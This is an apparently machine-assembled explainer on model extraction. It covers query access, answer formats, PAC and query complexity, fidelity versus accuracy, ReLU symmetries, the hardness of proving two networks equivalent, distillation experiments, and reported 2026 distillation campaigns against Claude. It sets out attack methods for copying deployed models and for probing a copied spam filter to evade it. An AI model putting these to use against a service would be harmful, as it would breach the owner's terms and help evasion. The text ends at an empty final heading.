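# Model extraction: what attackers aim for and how many queries it takes

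## What is model extraction, and what does the attacker see?

Model extraction, often called model stealing, means building a copy of a machine-learning model using only the model's answers to queries. The attacker sends inputs to the *target model*, written f, records the answers, and uses the recorded pairs to build a *copy*, written f̂ ("f-hat"), that behaves like the target. A *query* is one input sent to the target model, together with the answer it returns.

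A company trains a model, keeps it on its own servers and sells access through an API (application programming interface), which lets other people's programs send inputs over the internet and receive predictions. Theorists treat such a service as an *oracle*, which accepts any input x in the right format and returns the model's output, f(x). The attacker is a customer who can't see the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, but can choose each new input based on all the earlier answers.

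Some attacks need more information than an oracle provides. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists one that uses the model's gradients (how its output shifts as the input or the parameters change) and another that measures the electric power a chip draws while it runs the model. Model extraction differs from attempts to reconstruct a model's training data, although a copy of the model can help with those.

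Vaikuntanathan, Ozer and Yun (2026) point out in *Privacy*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that an attacker with unlimited queries can always copy a model that somebody managed to learn. They ask whether copying takes far fewer queries than the number of examples needed to train a model from scratch.

### Why owners care, and how the subject began

Querying a model was much cheaper than making one. Jagielski and colleagues cited a Google model of 340 million parameters, small by today's standards, that cost $61,000 in hardware per training run. They noted that collecting the training data is also expensive, and that searching for a good design often costs more than the final run. The same year, *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) listed the price of an online prediction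 as $0.0001 from Amazon and $0.0005 from Microsoft, so a million queries to the Amazon service would have cost $100.

A spam filter or fraud detector works less well once the people it is meant to stop can predict its decisions. A spammer with a copy of the filter can privately test thousands of wordings and send only the one that gets through. An attacker can also inspect a copy's parameters, look for inputs that trigger mistakes, or test whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and then use the results against the original. RAND's *Model Extraction* compares such copies to training ranges, where attackers find weaknesses before they approach the real target.

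The research also started with spam. In 2005 Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek studied how an adversary could reverse-engineer a filter by sending it messages and watching which ones it blocked. Their attack needed only the filter's yes-or-no decisions to recover a linear classifier, which adds up the weighted features of an input and compares the total with a cut-off. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues recovered the secret parameters of several common kinds of model from commercial prediction services. They needed few queries, largely because the services returned numerical confidence values, each of which gives the attacker an equation to solve. Chandrasekaran and colleagues credit the 2016 paper with introducing model extraction. That seems fair for the name and the commercial setting, though Lowd and Meek had already copied a classifier through its answers in 2005.

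Attackers have since begun to target the largest language models too. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused operators it linked to the Chinese firm Alibaba of running more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July. The traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day and came from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic considered fraudulent, according to *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. If those accounts sent all the traffic, they averaged roughly 43,000 queries each.

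The alleged purpose was *distillation*, which means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs, in this case to improve Alibaba's Qwen models. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) acknowledged this while accusing three other Chinese laboratories of attacks totaling about 16 million exchanges. The objection is to distilling someone else's model against the terms of service.

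The 151 million count and the attribution to Alibaba both come from Anthropic, the aggrieved party. The US government supports the general charge. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) includes Alibaba among six companies that drew billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models over "millions of exchanges", a much coarser figure. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times about an earlier version of the accusation, quotes a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime who called the charges an attempt to hold back Chinese technology. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment. The claim that heavy copying traffic exists looks well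 supported, but the exact number rests on one company's records. That number also measures what the operators sent, which may be far more than they needed. Their reported aim was to improve their own model, a looser goal than reproducing Claude answer for answer.

### What one answer contains

How much an attacker learns from a query depends on what the service returns. Most models studied in work on model extraction are classifiers, which sort an input into one of several classes. A language model is also a classifier in this sense, with the text so far as its input and each token in its vocabulary as a possible class for the next token.

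Inside a typical neural network, the last step before the answer produces one raw number for each class. These numbers are the *logits*. They can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so the network passes them through a function called *softmax*, which turns them into probabilities. For logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class i is

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)),

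where exp is the exponential function. Every exponential is positive, and dividing by their sum makes the results add up to 1. The resulting probability is the class's *score*.

Take an image classifier with three classes, cat, fox and dog, and a photograph for which the logits are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.389, 2.718 and 1, and their sum is 11.107. Division gives scores of about 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for fox and 0.090 for dog. A service could report this single prediction in five ways, here in order of increasing detail:

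| Kind of answer | What the attacker receives |
|---|---|
| Hard label | cat |
| Label with score | cat, 0.665 |
| Top-k scores (here k = 2) | cat 0.665, fox 0.245 |
| All scores | cat 0.665, fox 0.245, dog 0.090 |
| Logits | cat 2, fox 1, dog 0 |

Anyone who has the output in one row of the table can work out all the rows above it, but working out the rows below is harder. A hard label of "cat" could come from a confident prediction or a near tie. From all the scores together, the attacker can recover the gaps between the logits but not the one number that sets their common level. For example, logits of 12, 11 and 10 produce the same scores as 2, 1 and 0, because adding a constant to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

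If a model has only three classes, an attacker who sees the top two scores can work out the third, because the scores sum to 1. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens or more, so the top few scores leave most of the distribution unseen. A chat service that returns only text reveals even less, since it shows one token at each step and no scores. Such services usually pick the token at random in proportion to the scores, so it may not be the most likely one.

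Real services do not always fit the five rows. According to the comparison by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all returned confidence scores with their classifications in 2019. For decision trees, which reach a prediction through a chain of yes-or-no tests, Google and Microsoft also disclosed which leaf (the end point of the chain) an input reached. Two inputs can get the same label at different leaves, so the attacker learns more about the tree's structure than the label alone would reveal.

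### The vocabulary of learning theory

The attacker tries to work out an unknown function from examples of its behaviour. This is the central problem of learning theory, and the theorems about extraction use that field's terms. To illustrate those terms, suppose a spam filter reduces each message to a number between 0 and 1 and blocks the message if its number is at or above a hidden threshold w.

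The *hypothesis class* is the set of functions that the attacker assumes contains the target model. For the toy filter, it is the set of all thresholds between 0 and 1. For a more realistic filter, it might be the set of all linear classifiers in d dimensions, where d is the number of features the filter uses. Without such an assumption, the attacker could not determine from any finite number of answers how the target behaves on untried inputs.

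The standard definition of successful learning is *PAC learning*, short for "probably approximately correct". A learner receives labelled examples drawn at random from an unknown distribution. It must produce a function whose error, the share of inputs from that distribution it mislabels, is at most ε (epsilon). Because the random examples may be unrepresentative, the learner may fail with probability at most δ (delta). This guarantee must hold for every distribution. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, there must be at least a 95% chance that the copied threshold agrees with the filter on at least 99% of messages.

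This version of the definition assumes that some function in the hypothesis class fits the labels perfectly. Ordinary training data rarely satisfy this assumption, because people mislabel examples and the data are noisy. The assumption is more natural in extraction, where the labels come from the target model itself, provided that the attacker has guessed the right hypothesis class.

*Sample complexity* is the number of random examples the learner needs to meet the PAC guarantee. For the toy filter, if the learner sets its threshold at the lowest number it has seen the filter block, it errs only on messages between w and that number. This gap holds more than 1% of all messages only if every example missed the 1% of messages just above w. The probability that all m examples miss is 0.99^m, which drops below 0.05 at m = 299, so about 300 examples are enough.

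An attacker with access to an oracle can choose its own inputs instead of waiting for random examples. A *membership query* is a query on any input the learner constructs, including inputs that never occur naturally, such as an e-mail that consists of one word repeated five hundred times. (The name comes from the case of two labels, where the learner asks whether an input is a member of the set with the positive label.) Such inputs are awkward for a human to label, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues remark, but a prediction service labels them like any others.

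*Query complexity* is the number of queries an attacker needs to reach a stated goal. In the toy case, suppose that messages are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The attacker tests 0.5, then keeps testing the middle of whichever half must contain w. After seven queries, w is confined to an interval of length 1/128, which keeps the error below 1%. Learning from random examples would take 300 of them, and an unlucky draw could still leave the error above 1%.

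### Few queries and little computation are separate requirements

*Running time* is the number of computing steps the attacker needs to turn the answers into a copy. It is trivial in the toy example, but it doesn't always shrink along with the number of queries. A set of answers can contain all the information needed for a copy even when computing the copy from them is infeasible.

Vaikuntanathan and colleagues give an example in which the target model contains a secret string of n bits (zeros and ones). The model takes another string of n bits as input, counts the positions where both strings have a 1, and outputs 1 if the count is odd or 0 if it is even. It adds noise by flipping the output with a small probability p.

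Suppose first that the attacker sees only random inputs and their answers. A wrong guess at the secret disagrees with about half of the answers, while the true secret disagrees only with the share p that the noise has flipped. The chance that a given wrong guess fits the answers as well as the true secret shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, so a number proportional to n is enough to rule out every wrong guess. For n = 100 and p = 0.05, 300 examples are plenty. But the obvious method, checking each possible secret in turn, means checking 2^100 of them, about 1.3 × 10^30. The fastest known method, according to Vaikuntanathan and colleagues, is by Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman. Its running time grows roughly like 2^(n/log n), which is still far too fast for large n, and it uses about as many examples as steps.

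An attacker who can choose the inputs can find the secret one bit at a time. To find the first bit, she sends a random string, sends it again with its first bit flipped, and compares the two answers. If the secret has a 1 in that position, the count changes by one and the answers differ; if it has a 0, they match. Noise spoils the comparison with probability at most 2p, so she repeats it with fresh random strings and takes the majority result. The number of repetitions needed per bit grows only in proportion to log n. For n = 100 and p = 0.05, twenty pairs per bit are ample, or 4,000 queries in all. That is over ten times as many as the 300 random examples, but a laptop can process the answers in well under a second.

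## What counts as a successful copy?

A query count means little unless we know what the copy has to do. Seven queries were enough to copy the toy spam filter to within 1% error, but no finite number would have determined its threshold exactly. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish four goals, which the table lists from strictest to loosest. Here θ is the target's parameters, θ̂ is the copy's parameters, X is the set of all possible inputs, and y is the correct label of x.

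| Goal | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|
| Exact extraction | the same architecture, and θ̂ = θ |
| Functional equivalence | f̂(x) = f(x) for every x in X |
| Fidelity | the highest possible Pr[S(f̂(x), f(x))], with x drawn from a chosen distribution D_F |
| Task accuracy | the highest possible Pr[argmax f̂(x) = y], with (x, y) drawn from the task's distribution D_A |

"Argmax" picks the class with the highest score, so task accuracy is the share of inputs that the copy labels correctly. The formula doesn't include the target. Fidelity compares the copy with the target instead of the correct labels.

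The similarity function S defines what counts as a match. Jagielski and colleagues use label agreement, where S is 1 if both models rank the same class first and 0 otherwise. A stricter S could require the two models' scores to be within 0.01 of each other. The choice matters to an attacker who wants to test whether someone's record was in the training data, because such tests rely on the target's confidence. If the copy gives "cat" a score of 0.51 and the target gives it 0.99, the labels agree, but the copy would mislead that attacker.

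The distribution of inputs used to compare the copy with its target matters just as much. Ordinary data are the natural choice, but an attacker looking for adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake) cares whether the two models agree on altered inputs. In the 2019 experiments, copies that matched their target on about 93% of test images matched it on only about 60% of uniformly random inputs.

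Anyone with query access can estimate fidelity. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) defines it as the share of inputs in a finite reference set on which the copy and the target give the same label. Measuring it takes one query per reference input, while measuring task accuracy takes correct labels instead of queries. With 10,000 random reference inputs and a true fidelity of 95%, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points.

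Functional equivalence gives perfect fidelity on every distribution and under every similarity function, if the copy matches the target's full output. If the service returns only hard labels, a copy can match every label and still have different scores. For example, doubling the logits of the cat, fox and dog classifier never changes a label, but it raises the score for the cat photograph from 0.665 to 0.867.

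### Why exact parameters are out of reach

Exact extraction is impossible for many kinds of neural network, no matter how many queries the attacker sends. The standard example is the *ReLU network*. Each of its hidden units, or neurons, adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, then outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The next layer multiplies that output by its own weights.

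A network with one input and one hidden neuron might compute 3 · max(0, 2x − 1). The networks 1 · max(0, 6x − 3) and 6 · max(0, x − 0.5) have different parameters but give the same output for every x. This is because max(0, cz) = c · max(0, z) for any positive c, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the function unchanged.

The order of the neurons in a layer is also arbitrary, since the next layer only adds up their contributions. A network can contain dead neurons, which never affect the output. If every input lies between 0 and 1, a neuron that computes max(0, x − 2) always outputs 0, so nobody can detect it or its outgoing weight from the answers.

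A hidden layer of d₁ neurons has d₁ free scaling factors and d₁! possible orderings, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026). A layer of 32 neurons therefore has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orderings, each with infinitely many rescalings.

*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) groups parameter settings into *equivalence classes*. Two settings are equivalent if reordering and positive rescaling turn one into the other. All members of a class compute the same function, so the attacker can at best identify the target's class. Even that isn't always possible. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that some ReLU networks have additional symmetries, and that random weights produce such networks with non-zero probability. The same paper cites a proof that every architecture also has networks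 with no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) examines when a finite set of answers is enough to determine the class.

The attacker loses very little by this, because any member of the class makes the same predictions, and functional equivalence is enough for attacks that inspect the model's internal representations. The problem doesn't arise for some simpler models. A linear regression f(x) = a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d has only one set of parameters for each function, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that d + 1 well-chosen queries give enough equations to solve for all the parameters.

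### How accuracy and fidelity come apart

Suppose the target mislabels a share v of the inputs from some distribution and the copy mislabels a share c. These error rates limit how often the models can agree, but the agreement rate can still vary widely within those limits.

The inputs that at least one model gets wrong make up at most v + c of the total, and exactly v + c if the two models' mistakes don't overlap. Both models give the correct label on the rest, so they agree there. The lower limit on agreement is therefore 1 − (v + c), or 0 if that number is negative.

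For the upper limit, consider the inputs that exactly one model gets wrong. The models must disagree there, since one label is correct and the other isn't. If v is larger than c, the copy's mistakes can cover at most a share c of the target's, which leaves at least v − c that only the target gets wrong. The same argument works the other way round, so the models disagree on at least |v − c| of the inputs. Together,

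1 − (v + c) ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |v − c|.

If the target is 90% accurate and the copy is 92% accurate, v is 0.10, c is 0.08, and agreement can be anywhere from 82% to 98%. Agreement is 98% if the copy repeats four-fifths of the target's mistakes, with the same wrong labels, and makes no others. It is 82% if the two models are never wrong on the same input. With two classes and statistically independent mistakes, both models would be wrong on 0.8% of inputs, and they would agree on 83.6%.

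So a copy can be better than the target at the task and still predict the target's outputs poorly. No copy of this target can have both perfect accuracy and perfect fidelity, because a copy that never errs agrees with the target on exactly 90% of inputs, and a copy with perfect fidelity reproduces all the target's mistakes, which makes it 90% accurate.

One of the targets in Jagielski and colleagues' experiments labelled photographs of house numbers with 97.36% accuracy. A copy made with 250 queries reached 95.82% accuracy and 96.38% fidelity. Those two accuracies allow a fidelity anywhere from 93.18% to 98.46%. For its fidelity to be 96.38%, the copy must have been wrong on at least about 60% of the inputs that the target got wrong. This figure is approximate because the reported results are medians over the last 20 saved versions of the copy in each run. Some of the shared mistakes may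 come from images that are hard for any model, so they don't prove that the copy learned the target's particular quirks.

The gap between accuracy and fidelity narrows as the models improve. If the target and the copy are both 99% accurate, they agree on at least 98% of inputs. For a very accurate target, the distinction therefore matters mainly on unusual inputs, where high accuracy on ordinary data doesn't guarantee correct answers.

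### Thieves and scouts

Jagielski and colleagues connect the goals to two motives. A thief wants the benefit of an expensive model without paying for it and doesn't need to copy its mistakes, so task accuracy is enough. An attacker doing *reconnaissance* wants to prepare another attack on the target, such as an input that fools it, and needs fidelity in order to know what the target will do even when it is wrong. Aïvodji and colleagues adopt this distinction, calling the two kinds of attack "theft-motivated" and "reconnaissance-motivated".

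The earlier attacks that Jagielski and colleagues catalogue fit their categories fairly well. They list a 2017 attack by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, designed to find adversarial examples, under fidelity. They list Knockoff Nets, a 2019 method for stealing a model's functionality, under task accuracy. But they proposed the categories and sorted the papers themselves, and real attackers may want something other than what research papers aim for.

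There are exceptions. A company that steals a credit-scoring model to sell a cheap replacement may have customers whose procedures depend on the original's decisions. They would want the same decisions, including the wrong ones, so the company needs fidelity. A spammer copies a filter for reconnaissance but needs only one wording that gets through. A copy that is unreliable on most e-mail will do if it is right about the messages he plans to send, and he can try again if one is blocked. Some attackers may want the parameters themselves, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues treat as a separate aim from getting a free substitute.

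Pairing each motive with a goal is a reasonable default, but the goal depends more on which inputs the attacker cares about and how much a wrong prediction on them would matter.

### Adding a budget or a tolerance

The four goals describe the finished copy but not how many queries it takes to make. Chandrasekaran and colleagues include the query count by defining extraction as an experiment that the attacker passes or fails. The attacker knows the hypothesis class F and may send at most q queries to a target f from that class. It then outputs a copy, f̂. An error function Err, chosen in advance, measures how far f̂ is from f, and the attacker passes if Err(f̂) ≤ ε. The attack is an *ε-extraction* attack of complexity q and confidence γ if it passes with probability at least γ for every target in the class.

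In these terms, the binary search on the toy spam filter is a 0.01-extraction attack of complexity 7 and confidence 1. The d + 1 queries to a linear regression give a 0-extraction attack, also with confidence 1. The definition is demanding because it must hold for every target, so an attack that works on 99% of the models in the class but always fails on the rest doesn't qualify.

The definition is neutral between the four goals because the error function can measure almost anything. For functions of n bits, Chandrasekaran and colleagues use the share of all 2ⁿ inputs on which copy and target differ. For *halfspaces*, linear classifiers that give one label on each side of a flat boundary, they use the distance between the two models' weight vectors. They first scale each vector to length 1, because a halfspace's labels don't depend on the length of its weight vector. Results about ε-extraction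 are comparable only if they use the same error function.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, loosen functional equivalence instead. Computers round their numbers, so even an excellent copy will differ from the target in some distant decimal place. Two models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if

Pr[|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ, with x drawn from S.

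Here ε is the largest difference in output that still counts as a match, and δ is the share of inputs on which the outputs may differ by more. Setting both to 0 gives exact functional equivalence on S. Both letters have different meanings in PAC learning.

Carlini and colleagues copied one network that recognised handwritten digits and had about 100,000 parameters. They recovered its weights so closely that the copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most about 10⁻⁸ on all but one in a billion inputs (δ = 10⁻⁹). For δ = 0, the bound was about 4 × 10⁻⁸. Matching outputs this closely is a far stricter standard than label agreement, which a copy can meet even if its scores are wrong in the first decimal place.

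Under the definition in the lecture notes by Vaikuntanathan and colleagues, a copy succeeds only if making it takes far fewer queries than training from scratch. The copy must also perform well. If the target's loss on the task is at most ε, the copy's loss must be at most a constant multiple of ε. The notes describe the copy as approximating the target, but the formal condition concerns only performance on the task. If the loss is the share of mistakes, the agreement bounds still guarantee high agreement when the target is accurate. For example, a target with 1% error and a copy with 2% must agree on at least 97% of inputs.

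The efficiency condition makes sense for theoretical work because it isolates what oracle access adds to ordinary learning, but it is too narrow to describe theft. An attacker who sends as many queries as there were training examples doesn't meet the condition, yet may still save a lot of money if each answer costs a fraction of a cent and each original label required an expert.

### Why functional equivalence is hard to certify

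Checking whether a copy is functionally equivalent to the original can be infeasible even with the parameters of both models. Jagielski and colleagues prove that the problem is *NP-hard*, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

The proof starts from one member of that family, the *subset sum* problem, which is to decide whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to exactly a given total. A list of d numbers has 2^d subsets to consider. The proof turns any such list and total into two networks that are equivalent exactly when no subset adds up to the total.

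The first network always outputs 0. The second takes d inputs, each 0 or 1, which indicate the numbers to include. Its three hidden neurons all receive the sum s of the included numbers, and it outputs

max(0, s − T + ½) + max(0, s − T − ½) − 2 · max(0, s − T).

The output is ½ when s = T. It is 0 when s is T − 1 or less, because all three terms are 0, and when s is T + 1 or more, because the terms cancel.

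For the numbers 3, 5, 9 and 15 and T = 20, the second network outputs ½ on one of its 16 possible inputs, the one that selects 5 and 15, so the networks aren't equivalent. For T = 21, no subset adds up to 21, so the two networks behave identically. Checking every case is easy with four numbers, but with 100 there are about 10³⁰. A fast equivalence test would solve subset sum without checking each case.

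The same construction also limits extraction. If a deterministic attack on the second network gets only 0s in response to its queries, it can't distinguish this network from the first one and must produce the same copy for both. An attack that always succeeds would therefore have to query a solution of the puzzle whenever there is one, and if it were also fast, it would solve subset sum. Attacks that efficiently guarantee functional equivalence have to assume that the target isn't such a network.

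The proof depends on inputs being 0 or 1. If they can be any real numbers, s can take any value, and it becomes easy to find a point where the second network isn't 0. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) shows that a fast algorithm can decide whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one region, but that the same problem is NP-hard for two or more hidden layers, even when inputs can be any real numbers.

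Both results also apply to testing whether two networks are equivalent. Subtracting one network's output from the other's gives a network of the same depth, and the original two are equivalent if this network outputs 0 everywhere, which requires it to have a single region. Equivalence over all real inputs is therefore easy to test for networks with one hidden layer. With more layers, a fast equivalence test could also be used to check whether a network has only one region, since one could find its linear function near any typical point and test whether the network equals that function everywhere.

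Equivalence is still hard to verify when near-matches count. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that finding an input where two ReLU networks differ by at least ε is NP-complete, meaning it is one of the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, prove the same for finding an input where the top labels differ. A single such input disproves equivalence, and anyone can check it by running both models. But there may be no comparably short proof that no such input exists.

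These are worst-case results, and particular pairs of networks can be much easier to compare. Carlini and colleagues matched the neurons of the two networks, corrected for rescaling, and used the remaining differences in the weights to bound how far the outputs could differ. This gave guaranteed bounds for some of their copies. For others the matching failed even though the outputs agreed to within 2⁻⁴⁵ on practically all inputs, which led them to suspect symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. They also used an exact optimisation method, but only on small networks, because its running time can grow exponentially.

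The alternative is to test a sample of inputs, as Carlini and colleagues did with a billion per network. Sampling supports claims about nearly all inputs, but it can miss a rare exception. For example, two image classifiers might differ only when four particular pixels each have one particular value out of 256. About one random image in 4.3 billion meets that condition, so a billion samples would miss the difference about 79% of the time.

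Unlike these researchers, an attacker does not have both sets of weights. Queries alone can show that the copy differs from the original, but they cannot confirm that the two are equivalent unless the attacker knows enough about the hypothesis class that only one function in it fits the answers.

### When the target writes text

Label agreement is an unreliable measure of a copy when a language model picks its tokens at random. Suppose the model's next-token probabilities are 0.665 for "cat", 0.245 for "fox" and 0.090 for "dog". Two independent samples from this model match with probability 0.665² + 0.245² + 0.090², or about 51%. Over ten tokens with similar probabilities, the chance of identical text is about 0.1%, so even a perfect copy would almost always produce different text from the original and be judged a failure.

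The natural replacement is to compare distributions. Functional equivalence then means that both models give every possible continuation the same probability after every prompt. A common measure of fidelity is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. If the copy's scores are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the distance is ½ · (0.065 + 0.055 + 0.010) = 0.065. The two models' probabilities for any event, such as "the next token is cat or dog", then differ by at most 6.5 percentage points.

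Small differences can add up over a long answer. If the distance is at most η (eta) for every token, whatever text comes before it, the distance between the distributions of whole n-token answers is at most nη. So a distance of 0.001 per token guarantees only that the distance for a 500-token answer is at most 0.5. An attacker who sees text without scores also has to estimate the probabilities from repeated samples, which takes many queries for each prompt.

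Matched capability is the counterpart of task accuracy. A copy achieves it by solving as large a share of, say, programming problems as the target does. The copy's answers don't have to be worded like the target's, but somebody has to decide what counts as a solution, and there may be no agreed standard for an essay or a piece of advice. Where answers either pass or fail, the earlier bounds still apply. If two models solve 90% and 92% of the same problems, they have the same result on between 82% and 98% of them. Even where both succeed, they may write entirely different programs.

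## Why does training on a model's answers copy its accuracy but not all its predictions?

The most obvious way to copy a model is to train another one on its answers. The attacker needs no theory of how the target works, only suitable inputs and an ordinary training program. This is *learning-based extraction*, and it runs in a loop:

1. Collect inputs that resemble the ones the target normally handles, such as photographs for an image classifier.
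2. Send them to the target and store the answers.
3. Train a network to reproduce the stored answers.
4. Use the copy so far to choose or construct more inputs, often ones it classifies with little confidence, and return to step 2.

In step 3, the training program adjusts the copy's weights to lower a loss, usually the *cross-entropy*, −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, where pᵢ is the target's score for class i and qᵢ is the copy's. Suppose the target's scores for cat, fox and dog are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the copy's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is then about 0.901. It reaches its minimum, about 0.833, when the copy's scores equal the target's.

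*MER-Inspector* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tracked the queries in two attacks that repeat the loop. The early queries were easy inputs, far from the boundary between classes, and the later ones were closer to it. But many attacks, including those in the experiments below, skip step 4 and train once on a fixed batch of answers.

### Accuracy comes cheaply

In 2019 Jagielski and colleagues tried to copy an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram photographs. The classifier had 193 million parameters, and its 84.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, was among the best at the time. Its *top-5 accuracy*, the share of images whose correct class was among its five most likely, was 97.2%. The attacker had ImageNet's 1.3 million public training images without their labels, and used the classifier to label either all of them or a tenth. As a control, the researchers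 trained the same networks on ImageNet's own labels.

Training on the target's answers worked better than training on the original labels. With a tenth of the images, the larger of two copies reached a top-5 accuracy of 84.81%, against 83.50% for the control trained on the original labels. With all the images, it reached 94.26%, against 93.70%. That was still about three points below the target, because the attacker didn't have the billion photographs used to train the target.

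Querying the target added little to the agreement. The control network, trained on ImageNet's labels without any answers from the target, had a top-5 fidelity of 95.11%, and sending 1.3 million queries raised this to 96.24%. Two good classifiers agree on most images because both are right, so high fidelity alone is weak evidence that an attack copied anything specific to its target.

The student does copy some of the teacher's peculiarities. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) makes a similar comparison with classifiers for particle physics, which sort the sprays of particles that collisions produce. In all 30 teacher-student pairs, the student trained on a teacher's answers repeated more of that teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher. When two teachers disagreed about whether to accept a background event, a student was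 more likely to accept it if its own teacher did.

Jagielski and colleagues then asked how few queries an attacker needs. They trained targets on SVHN, the house-number photographs from the previous section, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. The attacker had all the training images but no labels, and could query the target on only a few of them. One set of copies learned only from the images the target had labelled. The other also learned from the remaining images through a *semi-supervised* method called MixMatch, in which the copy guesses labels for those images and trains on its guesses. Each cell below gives accuracy, then fidelity.

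| Data and method | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ordinary training | 79.25% / 79.48% | 89.47% / 89.87% | 94.25% / 94.71% |
| SVHN, MixMatch | 95.82% / 96.38% | 96.87% / 97.45% | 97.07% / 97.61% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 53.35% / 53.61% | 73.47% / 73.96% | 86.51% / 87.37% |
| CIFAR-10, MixMatch | 87.98% / 88.79% | 90.63% / 91.39% | 93.29% / 93.99% |

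On both datasets, 250 queries with MixMatch gave higher accuracy than 4,000 with ordinary training. The SVHN target had needed 73,257 labelled images to reach 97.36% accuracy, and the CIFAR-10 target had needed 50,000 to reach 95.75%. A classifier mostly has to learn how its inputs are grouped, and it can learn much of that from unlabelled images without any queries, so it needs the target's answers mainly to label the groups.

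The mistakes are harder to copy. As the last section showed, the SVHN copy made with 250 queries must have been wrong on at least about 60% of the inputs that the target got wrong. This lower limit is also about 60% for 4,000 queries, and just under 60% on CIFAR-10 for either number. The true shares may have risen, but there is no sign in the table that sixteen times as many queries brought the copies much closer to the target's errors, even though accuracy improved by 1.25 points on SVHN and 5.31 on CIFAR-10.

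### Same data, same settings, different models

Perhaps the attackers had too little information about the target. To test this, Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the target's training images, architecture and training settings. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and labelled the images by querying the target.

Training a neural network involves chance in at least three places. The program draws the initial weights at random and shuffles the examples into batches. A graphics processor (GPU) may also add numbers in a slightly different order each time. Computers round after every addition, so a different order can change the last digits of a sum, and thousands of training steps can amplify the difference. The first two sources depend on *seeds*, numbers that start the random generators. The researchers could reuse the target's seeds, but they did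 not try to remove the GPU noise.

They ran each combination ten times and measured agreement on ordinary test images, adversarial examples and images of uniformly random pixels.

| Inputs | Both seeds the same | Only batch order the same | Only initial weights the same | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
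| Random pixels | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

Reusing both seeds made almost no difference on test images but raised agreement by about six points on the other two kinds of input. No combination brought agreement near 100%.

The fidelity limit of about 93.4% that Jagielski and colleagues reported, even for an attacker with the exact training set, applies only to one small dataset, Fashion-MNIST, and one training recipe. The SVHN copies reached 97.61%. In a preliminary experiment on Fashion-MNIST in the same paper, fidelity started at 95% and rose to 96.5% when the attacker could also match the target's gradients, which an ordinary prediction service doesn't reveal. Even 93.4% is well above the 80% agreement guaranteed by two models that are each about 90% accurate, and it means that a copy was wrong on at least two-thirds of the inputs that the target got wrong.

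Nor does the first column isolate GPU noise, at least if the figures are agreement with the target. The target learned from the original labels and the copies learned from the target's answers, so the training runs differed even with identical seeds. (The paper's text describes the measurement as agreement among the ten copies, while the table's caption calls it fidelity. If the text is right, GPU noise would be the only difference left.)

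The low figures for random pixels are understandable, because the copies had learned only from pictures of clothing, which don't determine how a network should classify such inputs. An attacker who cared about random pixels could also query the model on them, but the experiment didn't try this.

Training on one set of answers can produce many different models that fit those answers about equally well, and which one results depends on chance. The choice makes little difference on typical inputs. When Jagielski and colleagues ranked the test images by how representative they were of their class, nearly all of 90 trained models agreed with the target on roughly the most typical half. The disagreements were concentrated among the less typical images. According to *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024), the limits of training on answers led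 researchers to develop attacks that compute the weights directly, and these can reach near-perfect fidelity on small networks.

### A proof about random networks

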